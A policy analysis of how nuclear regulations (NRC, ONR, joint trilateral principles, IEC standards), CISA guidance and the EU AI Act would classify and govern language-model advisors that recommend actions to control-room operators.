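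IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers nuclear safety systems. NRC regulations make it binding on newer plants, while many older ones follow its predecessor. It requires a safety system to keep working after any single failure and to be independent of other systems. Where operators must perform a safety action by hand because no automatic control does it, the displays they need for that action are part of the safety system. This provision could apply to a live advisor. To keep the advisor out of the safety system, the station must show that operators can perform these actions with their existing displays.

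Regulatory Guide 1.152 covers programmable devices in safety systems and accepts IEEE 7-4.3.2, a companion to IEEE 603. Developers must verify the software against its requirements and control changes to it, so the earlier difficulties with specifying and tracing a language model also apply here.

The independence requirement is manageable for a live advisor behind a one-way gateway, but harder to meet for one that drafts commands. Commands to start a main feedwater pump could stay within the ordinary control system, but commands to start an auxiliary pump would have to enter a safety system. The station would then need to show that no command from the advisor could prevent that system from performing its safety function.

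### Is it a critical digital asset?

The NRC's cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires plants to protect digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with support systems whose compromise would harm any of these functions. Regulatory Guide 5.71 calls the devices that need protection "critical digital assets."

Unlike NERC's test, the rule has no 15-minute limit. A search tool that helped staff decide whether to declare an emergency could be covered even if they had an hour to decide, because classifying an emergency is part of emergency preparedness. A search tool for routine maintenance usually wouldn't be covered. In either case, the station should keep its detailed security plans out of the tool, because NRC rules confine that information to computers that unauthorised people can't reach.

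The rule also covers attacks on data integrity. If an advisor is a critical digital asset, the station has to protect the manuals and notes the advisor reads, as well as its server. This requirement addresses the planted maintenance note more directly than IEC 62443's validation requirements do, although staff still have to find the false sentence.

Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes a network with five levels, numbered in the opposite direction to the Purdue model. Level 4 is the most protected and level 0 is the internet. Data can flow outwards from levels 4 and 3 but not back in. A live advisor could therefore run at level 2 or below, receive plant data and show its advice on a separate screen. In principle, its model could run in a vendor's cloud.

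But this works only if the advisor isn't a critical digital asset. If operators depend on it to respond to accidents, it probably is one, and it would normally have to move to level 3 or 4. A hosted model would then be impractical, and staff would have to carry in new manuals and model files on media they had checked for malware. The command-drafting advisor would probably have to be at level 3 or 4 from the start because it connects to the controls.

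The station must evaluate changes to critical digital assets before making them, so a vendor couldn't replace the model until the station had evaluated the change. As with NERC's rules, though, the evaluation covers protection against cyberattacks, not the quality of the model's advice.

### Has the operator's job changed?

NUREG-0711 is the NRC's guide for reviewing how a plant accounts for human factors. The applicant divides tasks between people and machines, analyses what each task requires, and designs the displays, procedures and training to match. It then puts crews in a simulator to see whether these all work together.

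That simulator test would be very useful for a live advisor because it would measure what operators do with the advice. NUREG-0711 calls for scenarios with failed instruments and displays, so advice that is wrong but stated confidently would be a natural addition. Some crews could get correct advice, some wrong advice and some none. If the crews with wrong advice isolated the wrong steam generator, the station's staff would find out before installing the advisor.

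But NUREG-0711 is a guide for NRC reviewers, so at an existing station it matters mainly when the station submits a change for their approval. If the station screens the advisor out under 50.59, the NRC may never ask for the simulator test, even though the test could show whether the screening was right.

Suppliers therefore have good reason to describe their tools as advisory. At the NRC's 2026 conference, an engineer from the reactor maker Westinghouse gave a talk subtitled "How Human-in-the-Loop Enables Faster Deployment" in the session *Me, Myself, and AI*. Keeping a person in charge may well speed up approval, but that person still needs enough time and information to judge the advice.

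### Who may operate the controls?

Under 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators may manipulate a reactor's controls, with a few exceptions such as supervised trainees. "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or the nuclear reaction. A licensed operator must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. The NRC gives these licences to individuals who pass examinations and meet medical requirements, so a model can't hold one.

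The search tool and the live advisor don't manipulate the controls. The command-drafting advisor is a less clear case, because the operator approves a sequence once and the software then carries out every step. Automatic systems already move control rods and valves at many plants, so the rule can't require a person to make every movement. A station could argue that an operator who approves the sequence is manipulating the controls, just like one who presses a button to start an automatic system. The NRC could answer that engineers specified and tested the automatic system in advance, while nobody had seen the advisor's sequence until shortly before the operator approved it.

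Another part of 50.54 covers equipment that may affect the reactor's power but isn't part of the controls, which can include feedwater equipment. People may operate it only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. An operator who clicks "approve" without reading the sequence has clearly consented to it, but may not have knowledge of it.

In an emergency, 50.54 also lets a station depart from its licence conditions if necessary to protect the public. At least one licensed senior operator must approve this first. An advisor could recommend a departure, but the senior operator would still make the decision and be responsible for it.

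| Rule | Procedure search tool | Live advisor | Command-drafting advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-related? | No | No, unless a credited operator action depends on it | Not if it reaches only ordinary controls; probably yes if it operates safety equipment |
| 50.59 | Usually passes the screening | Should go on to the eight criteria | Likely to need approval if it can affect important equipment |
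| Appendix B, IEEE 603 and Regulatory Guide 1.152 | Staff must still use approved documents | Apply if operators need its display for a required manual action | Must not interfere with safety systems |
| Cyber rule, 73.54 | Usually outside; may be covered if used in emergencies | Depends on how far operators rely on it | Almost certainly a critical digital asset |
| NUREG-0711 | Little effect | Changes how operators diagnose faults and plan responses | Also changes how they carry out actions |
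| 50.54 | No conflict | No conflict | Allowed at most with real operator approval |

### Rules that name a human task

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules could accommodate AI. The non-profit Southwest Research Institute carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024. It examined more than 500 regulatory guides and found potential gaps in 71. For each guide, it considered whether someone could use AI within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether the guide gave reviewers enough help to evaluate the result. Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight categories of gap.

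| Gap | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides imply that a person will do a task that AI could do |
| Special computations | Guides say too little about how to evaluate calculations made with AI |
| Testing before operation | Lists of systems to test may leave out AI |
| Control room habitability | Guides protect the people in the room, but an autonomous plant might have nobody there |
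| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides imply that people will do these jobs; this category has the most guides |
| Safety-related software | Existing guides are adequate but may need additions for AI |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve certain tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should learn if AI takes over some of their work |

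The main conflicts are with rules that explicitly or implicitly give a task to a person. Most NRC regulations require only that something gets done. If a regulation requires a station to monitor a temperature, the station can use better software to do it. But if the regulation requires a licensed operator to be present, software can't meet the requirement, however accurate it is. The regulations also generally leave the method of calculation open, though there are exceptions. For example, they call for physics-based methods in models of emergency core cooling.

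These rules assign decisions to a person partly because the NRC can examine an operator, suspend their licence and hold them responsible. Changing "the operator shall determine" to "the station shall determine" would allow AI a role in the decision, but it would also remove some of that individual accountability.

Using an advisor seems to avoid the conflict when the task is physical, such as closing a valve, because a person still performs it. This reasoning is less convincing when the task is a judgement. Suppose a procedure requires an operator to determine whether a cooling pump is working well enough to meet the licence. If the live advisor answers that it is and the operator copies that answer into the log, the operator has formally completed the task, but the advisor has made most of the judgement.

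The assessment comes closest to describing a language model advisor in its discussion of radiation safety. Companies may have a commercial incentive to use language models for work that radiation safety professionals and technicians now do. These "digital advisors" could keep track of regulations, monitoring programmes and recommended actions, and might write reports. But the guides imply that only certified professionals can perform certain tasks, reflecting the NRC's underlying requirements.

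For example, suppose a worker has 100 millirem left in their dose allowance for a job, and the radiation level in the room is 200 millirem an hour, so they can stay for 30 minutes. If the advisor misreads the survey as 20 millirem an hour, it will allow five hours. A worker who stayed that long would receive 1,000 millirem, a fifth of the annual legal limit. A qualified technician should notice that five hours is far too long, but only if they check the survey instead of just signing the advisor's report.

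The Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, which represents state regulators, has also formed a working group on AI in radiation protection. *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness* (Dennis, 2025) lists medical imaging, radiotherapy and dose measurement among the group's example applications. The group originally aimed to have recommendations ready in spring 2025.

The assessment leaves open whether operators should be trained only on the controls that people still use, and whether AI systems should have a switch that hands control back to operators. The switch makes sense for AI that runs equipment, but an operator with a live advisor already has control. The operator may be out of practice at diagnosing faults, so the station would have to keep training crews to do this without the advisor, which could crash during an accident or give wrong advice that they would need to recognise.

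### Why the NRC isn't planning an AI rule

The assessment recommended general guides on problems common to many uses of AI, such as data quality, testing for rare events and fail-safe design, rather than adding AI to 71 guides separately. An NRC working group considered what to do with these recommendations. Dennis (2025) presented the group's conclusions in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* at a public workshop on 24 September.

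The group compared nine options and preferred five: a technical report in the NRC's NUREG series, a research information letter, interim staff guidance, a desk guide for staff, and one regulatory guide covering all AI. It ranked four lower: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on consensus AI standards, changing nothing, and making new regulations.

Dennis gave the same reason for all four low rankings: the known uses of AI in the nuclear sector and the maturity of the technology. This makes sense for new regulations, because rulemaking is slow and a detailed rule based on today's few uses could be out of date by the time it took effect. As for consensus standards, the gap assessment had already found that standards from professional societies don't readily address the gaps. According to Nuclear Engineering International, existing AI standards typically cover ethics, safety and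 transparency, and it is difficult to get practical guidance from them.

The group recommended that each part of the NRC choose the type of guidance that suits it, beginning with the topics where AI will affect regulated work, such as online monitoring and AI for cybersecurity. Advice to operators isn't among the group's examples, so guidance on live advisors may have to wait until a company proposes one. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but a company may not want to go first without knowing what evidence the NRC will accept. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

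To get around this, companies at a September 2024 workshop asked for regulatory sandboxes in which they and the NRC could work through safety-related uses of AI together, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*. The Nuclear Energy Institute also wanted the rules to stay flexible. A sandbox could let a station collect evidence on a live advisor in a simulator before having to defend a 50.59 decision.

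### A practice review of an AI system

To try out what an NRC review might involve, Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock application for an AI system and Sandia National Laboratories evaluated it. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025), presented at the September 2025 workshop, describes the exercise.

The application was for PRO-AID, Argonne's physics-based fault-finding program. It monitored equipment that purifies liquid sodium at a test facility and ranked possible faults by probability. Its answers are much easier to check than a language model's, but a live advisor does a similar job, so many of the reviewers' questions would apply to it too.

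Sandia first checked whether the application was ready for review. It rated the application on performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability, each with four levels. On performance, for example, a system tested only on a broad benchmark reaches level 2. Level 3 requires tests on the specific task, and level 4 requires tests with the end user and good estimates of uncertainty. A vendor that cited only a general benchmark for a live advisor would therefore reach level 2. A "black box" is at level 1 on transparency.

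The reviewers then asked how accuracy varied with each input, what happened when a sensor failed, and how staff would combine the results with their maintenance procedures. The first question would be much harder to answer for a language model, because the operator's wording is also an input and has no fixed range.

Vilim and colleagues note that the most accurate model may not produce the safest system. The evaluation also covered whether people would misread the output or trust it too much. But they leave for future work how to derive the required accuracy from its effect on safety. The exercise therefore gives a supplier a good list of questions to prepare for, but not the accuracy its model must reach.

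The project report was due in early 2026, and the team went through a draft at an NRC symposium on 12 March, according to NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The NRC (2026) promised an update on its "regulatory readiness plans" at the next workshop, which was scheduled for 15 September 2026, but the agenda it had posted by mid-August named only the opening speaker.

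### Does the 2026 overhaul change any of these rules?

The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook under Executive Order 14300, which directs it to speed up licensing. So far the rewrite hasn't changed any rules that matter for an advisor. The first major reactor rule it finalised under the order, in October 2026, lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). A company that tried an advisor at one of these reactors might be able to use the results in its application, but it would have to identify any differences from the commercial plant that could affect safety.

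Two larger proposals could matter more. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026 that would change eight parts of the NRC's regulations. The eight include Part 50, which contains 50.54, 50.59 and Appendix B, but not Part 55 on operators' licences or Part 73 on security. The proposal would also update quality assurance standards, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*.

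gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that the other proposal, from September, would add flexibility in licensing control room staff at existing and new plants. This proposal comes closer to the rules that assign tasks to people. But making it easier for people to get or keep a licence would not allow software to hold one.

### Is nuclear AI unregulated?

The NRC considers its current framework "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance may help in some areas. (The NRC's pages now use the term "super intelligence" for AI, under a September 2026 executive order.) No NRC regulation sets requirements specifically for AI, which partly supports critics who call AI in nuclear plants unregulated. The joint principles paper from the US, UK and Canadian regulators isn't binding, and in November 2026 the NRC still described updated guidance as possible future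 work.

An advisor that a station relies on for safety or connects to important controls would face quality assurance, independence and cybersecurity rules as strict as any discussed so far. Those rules could keep it out of the control room even without mentioning AI. In February 2025, an NRC data scientist called the regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), but flexible rules can still be hard to meet.

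The critics have a better case about a live advisor that the station classifies as not safety-related. The station's engineers could decide that the advisor has no adverse effect on operators and run it outside the protected network. They would then need no NRC approval, simulator trial or test of the advice. The NRC's own working group ranked making no changes among its less desirable options, which also suggests that "generally sufficient" is a slight overstatement.

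The disagreement is therefore mostly about the 50.59 screening. The NRC could close much of the gap without a new regulation by telling stations that they must always evaluate software that recommends actions to operators against the eight criteria. Until it does, an inspector who questioned an advisor already in use would have to start with the station's own explanation of why the change wasn't adverse.

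## How do nuclear authorities grade AI by consequence and autonomy?

The US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators grade AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI decides without a person. A live advisor has low autonomy, but it can still fall into the most demanding group if operators have no time to check its advice. The international standards for nuclear equipment grade functions only by their importance to safety, so the same advisor can rank differently under them. Neither scheme determines whether a plant may use a language model. In the UK, the plant would have to make its own case that the advisor is safe enough.

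### The four regions

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC set out their scheme for grading AI by consequence and autonomy in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). According to its disclaimer, the paper is neither requirements nor guidance. If one regulator accepts a use of AI, the other two may still refuse it.

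The scheme has four regions. In region 1, AI helps a person decide something that has little or no effect on safety or security, and the plant has the most freedom. In region 2, AI makes that kind of decision itself, perhaps under supervision, so people have less time to correct a fault.

In region 3, a person still decides, but an error could significantly affect safety, such as when AI helps engineers design a safety system. The plant needs a robust process for verifying every output. Region 4 covers uses like AI-optimised control and protection, where nobody may be able to verify the output in time. Either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the harm when it doesn't.

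The boundary between regions 3 and 4 therefore depends on how much time the operator has, as well as on who decides. Suppose a steam generator tube breaks and a live advisor identifies generator B as the leaking one. The advisor belongs in region 3 if the operator has time to compare the radiation readings from each generator before isolating one. Otherwise, it is effectively in region 4, even though it only displays text.

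AI uses in Region 1 can also have hidden risks. In one of the paper's examples, AI analyses a turbine's maintenance data and finds work that the plant could cut. With less maintenance, the turbine trips more often and shuts down the reactor, which puts extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. Bad advice caused the same problem for the distillation column's shutdown.

| Advisor | Most likely region | What could change it |
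|---|---|---|
| Procedure search tool | 1 | Region 3 if staff rely on it in emergencies or for work on safety systems |
| Live advisor | 1 for ordinary equipment; 3 for accident response | Region 4 if operators can't check serious advice in time |
| Command-drafting advisor | 2 for ordinary equipment; 4 if it can operate safety systems | Arguably region 1 or 3 if operators verify every sequence before it runs |

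The advisor that drafts commands is the hardest to grade for autonomy. The paper treats AI decisions supervised by a person as higher autonomy, but it doesn't say whether a person who approves a sequence the AI drafted is supervising the AI's decision or making their own.

### Advice on design, maintenance and staff

One of the paper's examples, AI that helps reactor operators make decisions, is close to the live advisor. No standard specifically covers such a system. The regulators would expect the plant to find the nearest standards, such as those for control rooms and safety software, identify where they don't fit, and manage the remaining risk by other means. Most of the software requirements wouldn't fit a language model.

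The regulators know of no method for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail, and they think testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. Safety may therefore have to come from the equipment around the AI. They recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, and conventional software to limit the AI's inputs and outputs. The power-flow check on switching sequences is one such limit.

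They also suggest dividing AI into modules, as OATI did with CAISO's Genie, so that engineers can trace a wrong answer to the module that caused it. A live advisor could use one module to read alarms, another to select a procedure and a third to write the explanation.

The plant should monitor the AI's performance throughout its life, control changes to it, and reassess it before using it for something else. For example, a fire-detection camera system that works in an auxiliary building may not work in a room full of safety equipment. The paper also warns about "off-label use", in which developers train AI for decisions in one field and then adapt it to another. Most language model advisors have a similar history, because developers trained the underlying model on general text before anyone adapted it to a nuclear plant.

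The paper's advice on human factors starts with the point that operators can memorise the logic of a control circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but can't do this with a language model. The paper recommends deciding in advance which tasks belong to the AI and which to people, training staff to recognise AI failures, and keeping enough qualified people to do the work. It also suggests displaying the AI's uncertainty and raising an alarm when its performance is questionable. This is easier for software that estimates a pressure than for a language model, which can express great confidence in a number it invented.

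### Errors that nobody would notice

Since the joint paper, the NRC has published its gap assessment, and ONR has published research that extends the four regions. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), by the British safety consultancy Adelard, uses four levels of autonomy: informative, advisory, limited control and fully autonomous. Informative and advisory systems both rank as low risk on autonomy alone, but Adelard warns that either could be high risk if it might mislead operators about critical decisions.

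Adelard also adds a test of whether people or monitoring software would notice a failure. If they would, the risk is low for a safety-related function and medium for a safety-critical one. If they wouldn't, the risk rises to medium and high respectively. (Unlike the NRC, Adelard uses "safety-related" for functions with a minor effect on safety.) Plausible but wrong output counts as undetectable, so this grading suits language models better than the four regions do.

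Adelard lists chat assistants for operators among the systems a plant could deploy first, provided the plant has a solid argument that their failures can't interfere with safety functions. Yet the route map puts AI in control rooms and general-purpose AI tools in its last phase, 3 to 10 years away. An office search tool fits the early group, while a live advisor in the control room seems closer to the last phase.

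### The older classification has no place for autonomy

Nuclear engineers had a way to grade functions before AI. IEC 61226 sorts them into three categories. Category A functions, such as shutting down the reactor, play the main part in preventing an accident from having unacceptable consequences. Category B functions complement them, and category C functions have an auxiliary or indirect role.

IEC 61513, the nuclear counterpart of IEC 61508, sets requirements for the systems that perform these functions. IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, and IEC 62138 covers software for categories B and C. The categories are based on what a function contributes to safety, so isolating a leaking steam generator is in the same category whether a person or a computer decides to do it.

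Suppose operators can identify the leaking generator with their existing instruments, and the live advisor only offers a second opinion. An assessor would probably put the advisor in category C or leave it unclassified, because its role is auxiliary. Under the joint scheme it belongs in region 3 or 4, because a wrong answer could lead the crew to isolate the wrong generator. An assessor could bring the two classifications closer by considering the harm wrong advice could cause when choosing the category.

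The joint scheme can also be the more lenient of the two. Suppose operators need the advisor because they would take too long to find the decisive reading among hundreds, although they can check it in seconds. The advisor then performs part of a category A or B function, and a language model has little chance of meeting the software standards. The joint scheme would place it in region 3, where the plant might still justify it with a robust check on every answer.

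The joint paper connects the two schemes only loosely. CNSC, ONR and NRC say that an AI system's safety classification will depend partly on whether someone can verify its output by other means, but they give no rule for converting a region into a category. ISO/IEC TR 5469 combines the two ideas more directly, since its usage levels distinguish AI that can decide automatically within a safety function from AI that can't.

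### RegLab's practice case

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs RegLab, a project in which regulators, plant companies and developers work through hypothetical uses of new technology. The NEA's *International RegLab Project* describes four exercises between March 2025 and August 2027. Taking part doesn't mean a regulator endorses the technology, and it isn't a shortcut to approval.

The first exercise concerned AI that monitors real-time data from many sensors for abnormal behaviour. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* lists four aims for it: detecting faults early, managing changes in risk, scheduling maintenance, and justifying operation closer to the plant's limits. The same software could serve all four, but a missed anomaly would matter most in the last, because the plant would have less margin. The use could move from region 1 to region 3 even if the software and its autonomy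 stayed the same.

The participants wrote a mock safety, security, safeguards and environmental case for this system. (Safeguards are measures to stop anyone diverting nuclear material to weapons.) They examined the case over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). About 30 people attended the October 2025 workshop in Toronto.

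The resulting report, published in 2026, found significant potential value in such monitoring, but technical justification was still a challenge. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises two main difficulties. First, AI systems must be able to "show their working" in a form that people can measure and audit. Even then, the plant still needs independent layers of protection when the safety consequences are high. Second, AI systems need good, representative data.

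The need for independent protection applies just as much to a language model. Nuclear News also reports a suggestion to check AI output against fixed rules or a physics model, which works for a language model when its advice is definite enough for a program to check. The participants' concern that access to real-time data could shift legal responsibility also applies to a live advisor, particularly if a regulator can see the same data and advice as the operator.

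The conclusion about explanations is harder to apply to language models. An anomaly detector can show which sensor readings differed from expected values and by how much, but a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Adelard asks whether a model's written reasoning explains its decision or only provides a record that people can follow.

The recommendations on data and boundaries are based mainly on narrower models, such as a detector trained on a plant's own sensor data. The plant can check that data and stop the detector from working in conditions the data doesn't cover. For example, if the data covers only reactor power between 80 and 100 per cent, a simple rule can switch the detector off at 60 per cent. A plant that buys a language model usually can't inspect the training data, and no single reading shows when an operator's question is too unfamiliar for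 the model. The plant can check the manuals the advisor retrieves and restrict the questions operators may ask, but these measures give it much weaker control.

In the second exercise, at a workshop in Korea in May 2026, participants considered AI agents that plan maintenance, both with human supervision and fully autonomously, according to OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026). This exercise may be more relevant to language models because developers usually build such agents on them, but maintenance planning allows more time for checking than an accident does.

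Canada's CNSC is a member of RegLab and has worked with ONR and the NRC on disruptive technologies since March 2022, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also cooperates with RegLab. Its report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, is a broad introduction that covers data, explainability and the human interface. In April 2026 the IAEA was preparing a follow-up on safety and security, according to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026).

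### How a goal-based regime could admit an advisor

UK nuclear law is mostly goal-based, which means it specifies the result and leaves a plant's operator to show how it will be achieved. Prescriptive rules instead specify what a plant must have or do. Under UK law, operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that any further reduction would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. They present their argument and evidence for this in a safety case.

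A live advisor can fit none of the categories in a prescriptive rule, as might happen in the US if a licensee screens it out as having no adverse effect. Under a goal-based rule, the licensee must assess whether the advisor changes the risk. Bad advice can change the risk, so the safety case should cover the advisor even if no standard mentions language models. But many US rules also specify only a result, and UK licensees grade the safety significance of their own modifications, so they could underrate an advisor too.

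ONR concludes that goal-based regulation can accommodate AI better than a rules-based regime, where standards need time to mature. ONR was assessing its own system, and its conclusion, based on a seven-month project with industry, isn't a formal regulatory position. The project found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with UK regulation. But it covered only single-task models that don't learn in service, proposed for inspecting welds and sorting or measuring nuclear waste.

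One of these tools is an advisor, though not a language model. It would analyse video of radioactive sludge dropping, estimate how runny the sludge is and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to get at least two out of every three drops right. A target this modest might be acceptable because qualified staff make the final decision and the plant has other layers of protection. Engineers can also test the tool by dropping materials of known runniness and counting its errors. There is no comparable test for a language model's answer to "What should I do?", and ONR acknowledges that a narrow model can be easier to validate than generative AI with many uses.

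The project organised its mock cases around three claims, which would also work for a live advisor:

- **The requirements are clear enough.** "Recommend the right action" is too vague to test. "Select the matching procedure from an approved list, or report that none matches" is much better.
- **The system meets them at the start.** The plant could use the kind of simulator trial that NUREG-0711 describes and give some crews wrong advice.
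- **The system will continue to meet them.** The plant would need to fix the model version, control the documents it reads and decide what to retest after each change.

The plant must also compare the advisor with the alternatives. If a better alarm display or a conventional diagnostic program would help operators as much with less uncertainty, a language model would be hard to justify. ONR notes that real-world data for such comparisons is often scarce.

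This flexibility puts a heavy burden on the plant. For computer-based safety systems, UK practice calls for evidence of excellent development and an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) finds that AI makes both difficult. It adds that developers generally can't eliminate hallucinations from language models, so the wider system has to catch them.

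A plant can't pass this work to its vendor either, and it stays legally accountable whatever the contract says. ONR expects the plant to be an "intelligent customer", with enough expertise to understand how a purchased system fails and whether it is suitable. That expertise is scarce in the nuclear industry, and a vendor may withhold details of its model to protect its intellectual property.

For now, each use of AI will probably need its own framework of evidence. The first plant to propose a live advisor would therefore have to work out what to prove without knowing whether ONR would accept it. ONR suggests starting with strict controls and relaxing them as the plant gains experience. A plant might start by having a second operator independently check every recommendation. But years of routine use would provide little evidence about rare accidents, so the plant would need simulator results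 before relaxing that check for emergencies.

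## What do government guidance and the EU AI Act say about advisors?

Government guidance warns plants not to let language models make safety decisions, but it does not rule out using them to recommend actions to operators. The EU AI Act could classify a live advisor on the power grid as high-risk even if a person makes every decision. The classification depends largely on the advisor's intended purpose, and the official draft examples conflict. The duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, and many advisors already on the market by then won't be subject to them.

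### Is a recommendation a safety decision?

The joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they hallucinate. This looks like a warning against most advisors.

A supplier could answer that its advisor doesn't make decisions, and other parts of the guidance support this. The definition of AI lists recommendations and decisions separately, and the table of AI uses by Purdue level includes recommendations that support operators' decisions at level 3. The agencies put language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, but one could also fit at level 3, because that entry covers "AI models" in general, while the entry above it, on predictive maintenance, refers mainly to predictive models. However, the only example in the level 3 entry is measuring operations, which is much less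 risky than choosing a breaker.

The reason for the warning also applies to advice. The agencies worry that operators will make decisions based on hallucinated information, which could damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. A live advisor would cause harm in the same way. If the operator has no time to check a recommendation, it makes little practical difference that the operator formally decides.

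The word "safety" also limits the sentence, because in this guidance it means functional safety. A suggestion to cut the heat to a distillation column is ordinary operating advice as long as the automatic shutdown works. Bypassing that shutdown is a safety decision, so an owner who follows the guidance shouldn't rely on a language model for it. The overloaded line is in between, because moving 80 megawatts is mainly a reliability measure, but a line that sags into trees can start a fire.

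The agencies suggest that when AI only makes recommendations, those recommendations should go through the plant's existing change management process. That process suits advice about next month's maintenance, but not advice about an overload that the operator has fifteen minutes to deal with. The agencies urge more caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The command-drafting advisor is close to this kind of AI, although the operator's approval provides the human involvement that the agencies want.

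### Logs, one-way data and warnings from vendors

Much of the practical guidance fits a live advisor well, and some of it fills gaps in NERC's rules. CISA and its partners want owners to log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from any user's or machine's. These logs would preserve the advisor's advice, which CIP-007 doesn't require owners to keep.

Government guidance favors designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI without giving it a persistent connection back into the network. Data going to a business network should pass through a one-way transfer and a staging area that the owner audits. Like the zones and conduits of IEC 62443, this design suits the live advisor but not the one that drafts commands.

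Owners should also set thresholds at which the plant stops using the AI and returns to conventional automation or manual work. Their safety procedures and incident plans should cover failures of the AI, including how to bypass or replace it. A threshold is easy to set for a demand forecast, because the owner soon learns the real demand. An advisor's error rate is much harder to measure during operation, so an owner might have to use a substitute measure, such as how often repeated runs give different answers.

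For language model advisors, the most useful recommendation is that vendors tell customers if they discover signs that the AI "can provide improper advice". CIP-013 doesn't require that notice, so a vendor could comply with a utility's purchasing plan without ever mentioning that a new model confuses breaker numbers. The agencies also suggest asking where the vendor hosts the model, whether the model can run on site without constant internet access, and whether the operator can turn off the AI features. Because the guidance is voluntary, a utility gets these commitments only if it negotiates them into the contract.

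Before doing any of this, an owner should check whether an established technology would be enough. For the overloaded line, conventional optimisation software would often be enough.

CISA and its partners acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly written for office IT, that AI decisions are hard to trace in an audit, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. It is also unclear whether tools for explaining AI are good enough for OT. The agencies still ask owners to keep validating AI against "stringent OT performance and safety regulations". They list three documents from the European standards body ETSI as leading AI standards, but all three are about cybersecurity, so owners have no standard for testing the advice itself.

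For risk management, the guidance refers owners to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. The framework organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST adapts it to particular technologies or sectors through documents called profiles. The 2024 profile on generative AI covers hallucination, which NIST calls confabulation, and people's tendency to rely too much on AI. An owner could use this profile to list an advisor's risks, but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

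### Which infrastructure does the AI Act cover?

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. They include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Companies may sell and use high-risk systems, but they must meet extra requirements.

This entry probably doesn't cover two of the three settings in the running examples. The entry doesn't mention chemical plants, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude oil refining from the gas category, so advice on a distillation column normally wouldn't be covered unless the column treats natural gas. The guidelines also exclude safety components in nuclear energy production, which probably rules out advice on a nuclear station's feedwater pumps. The entry could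 still cover AI in the station's electrical parts.

An advisor outside Annex III can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment, such as some pressure equipment. This is more likely to matter for AI built into a machine or vessel than for an advisor that a plant buys separately.

For the grid, the European Commission adds the condition that an AI system is high-risk only if the government has designated the company using it as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same advisor could therefore be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small distributor. A vendor may not know which of its customers are designated, because they don't have to disclose it. The Commission says a designated company can require compliance in its contract without giving the reason.

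### What counts as a safety component?

The EU changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property.

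Two new paragraphs in Article 6 deal with borderline cases. The first excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, automation or convenience. The second reverses that exclusion for any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Recital 7, which explains the change, is worded more loosely than the article. It excludes AI intended solely for "functions related to user assistance" and applies the words "non-safety related" only to quality control. A supplier of a live advisor would naturally cite this recital, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it. Calling an advisor "user assistance" therefore doesn't guarantee that it is excluded if a wrong recommendation could endanger people.

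The supplier can't rely on the operator's role either. The European Commission considers that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so it doesn't affect whether the system falls within Annex III. NERC's standards are much less definite on this point.

Another part of the draft gives the supplier a better argument. It counts AI as a safety component only if the AI directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes AI that is supportive or informational. The examples show that this distinction is hard to apply.

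| Example in the draft guidelines | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
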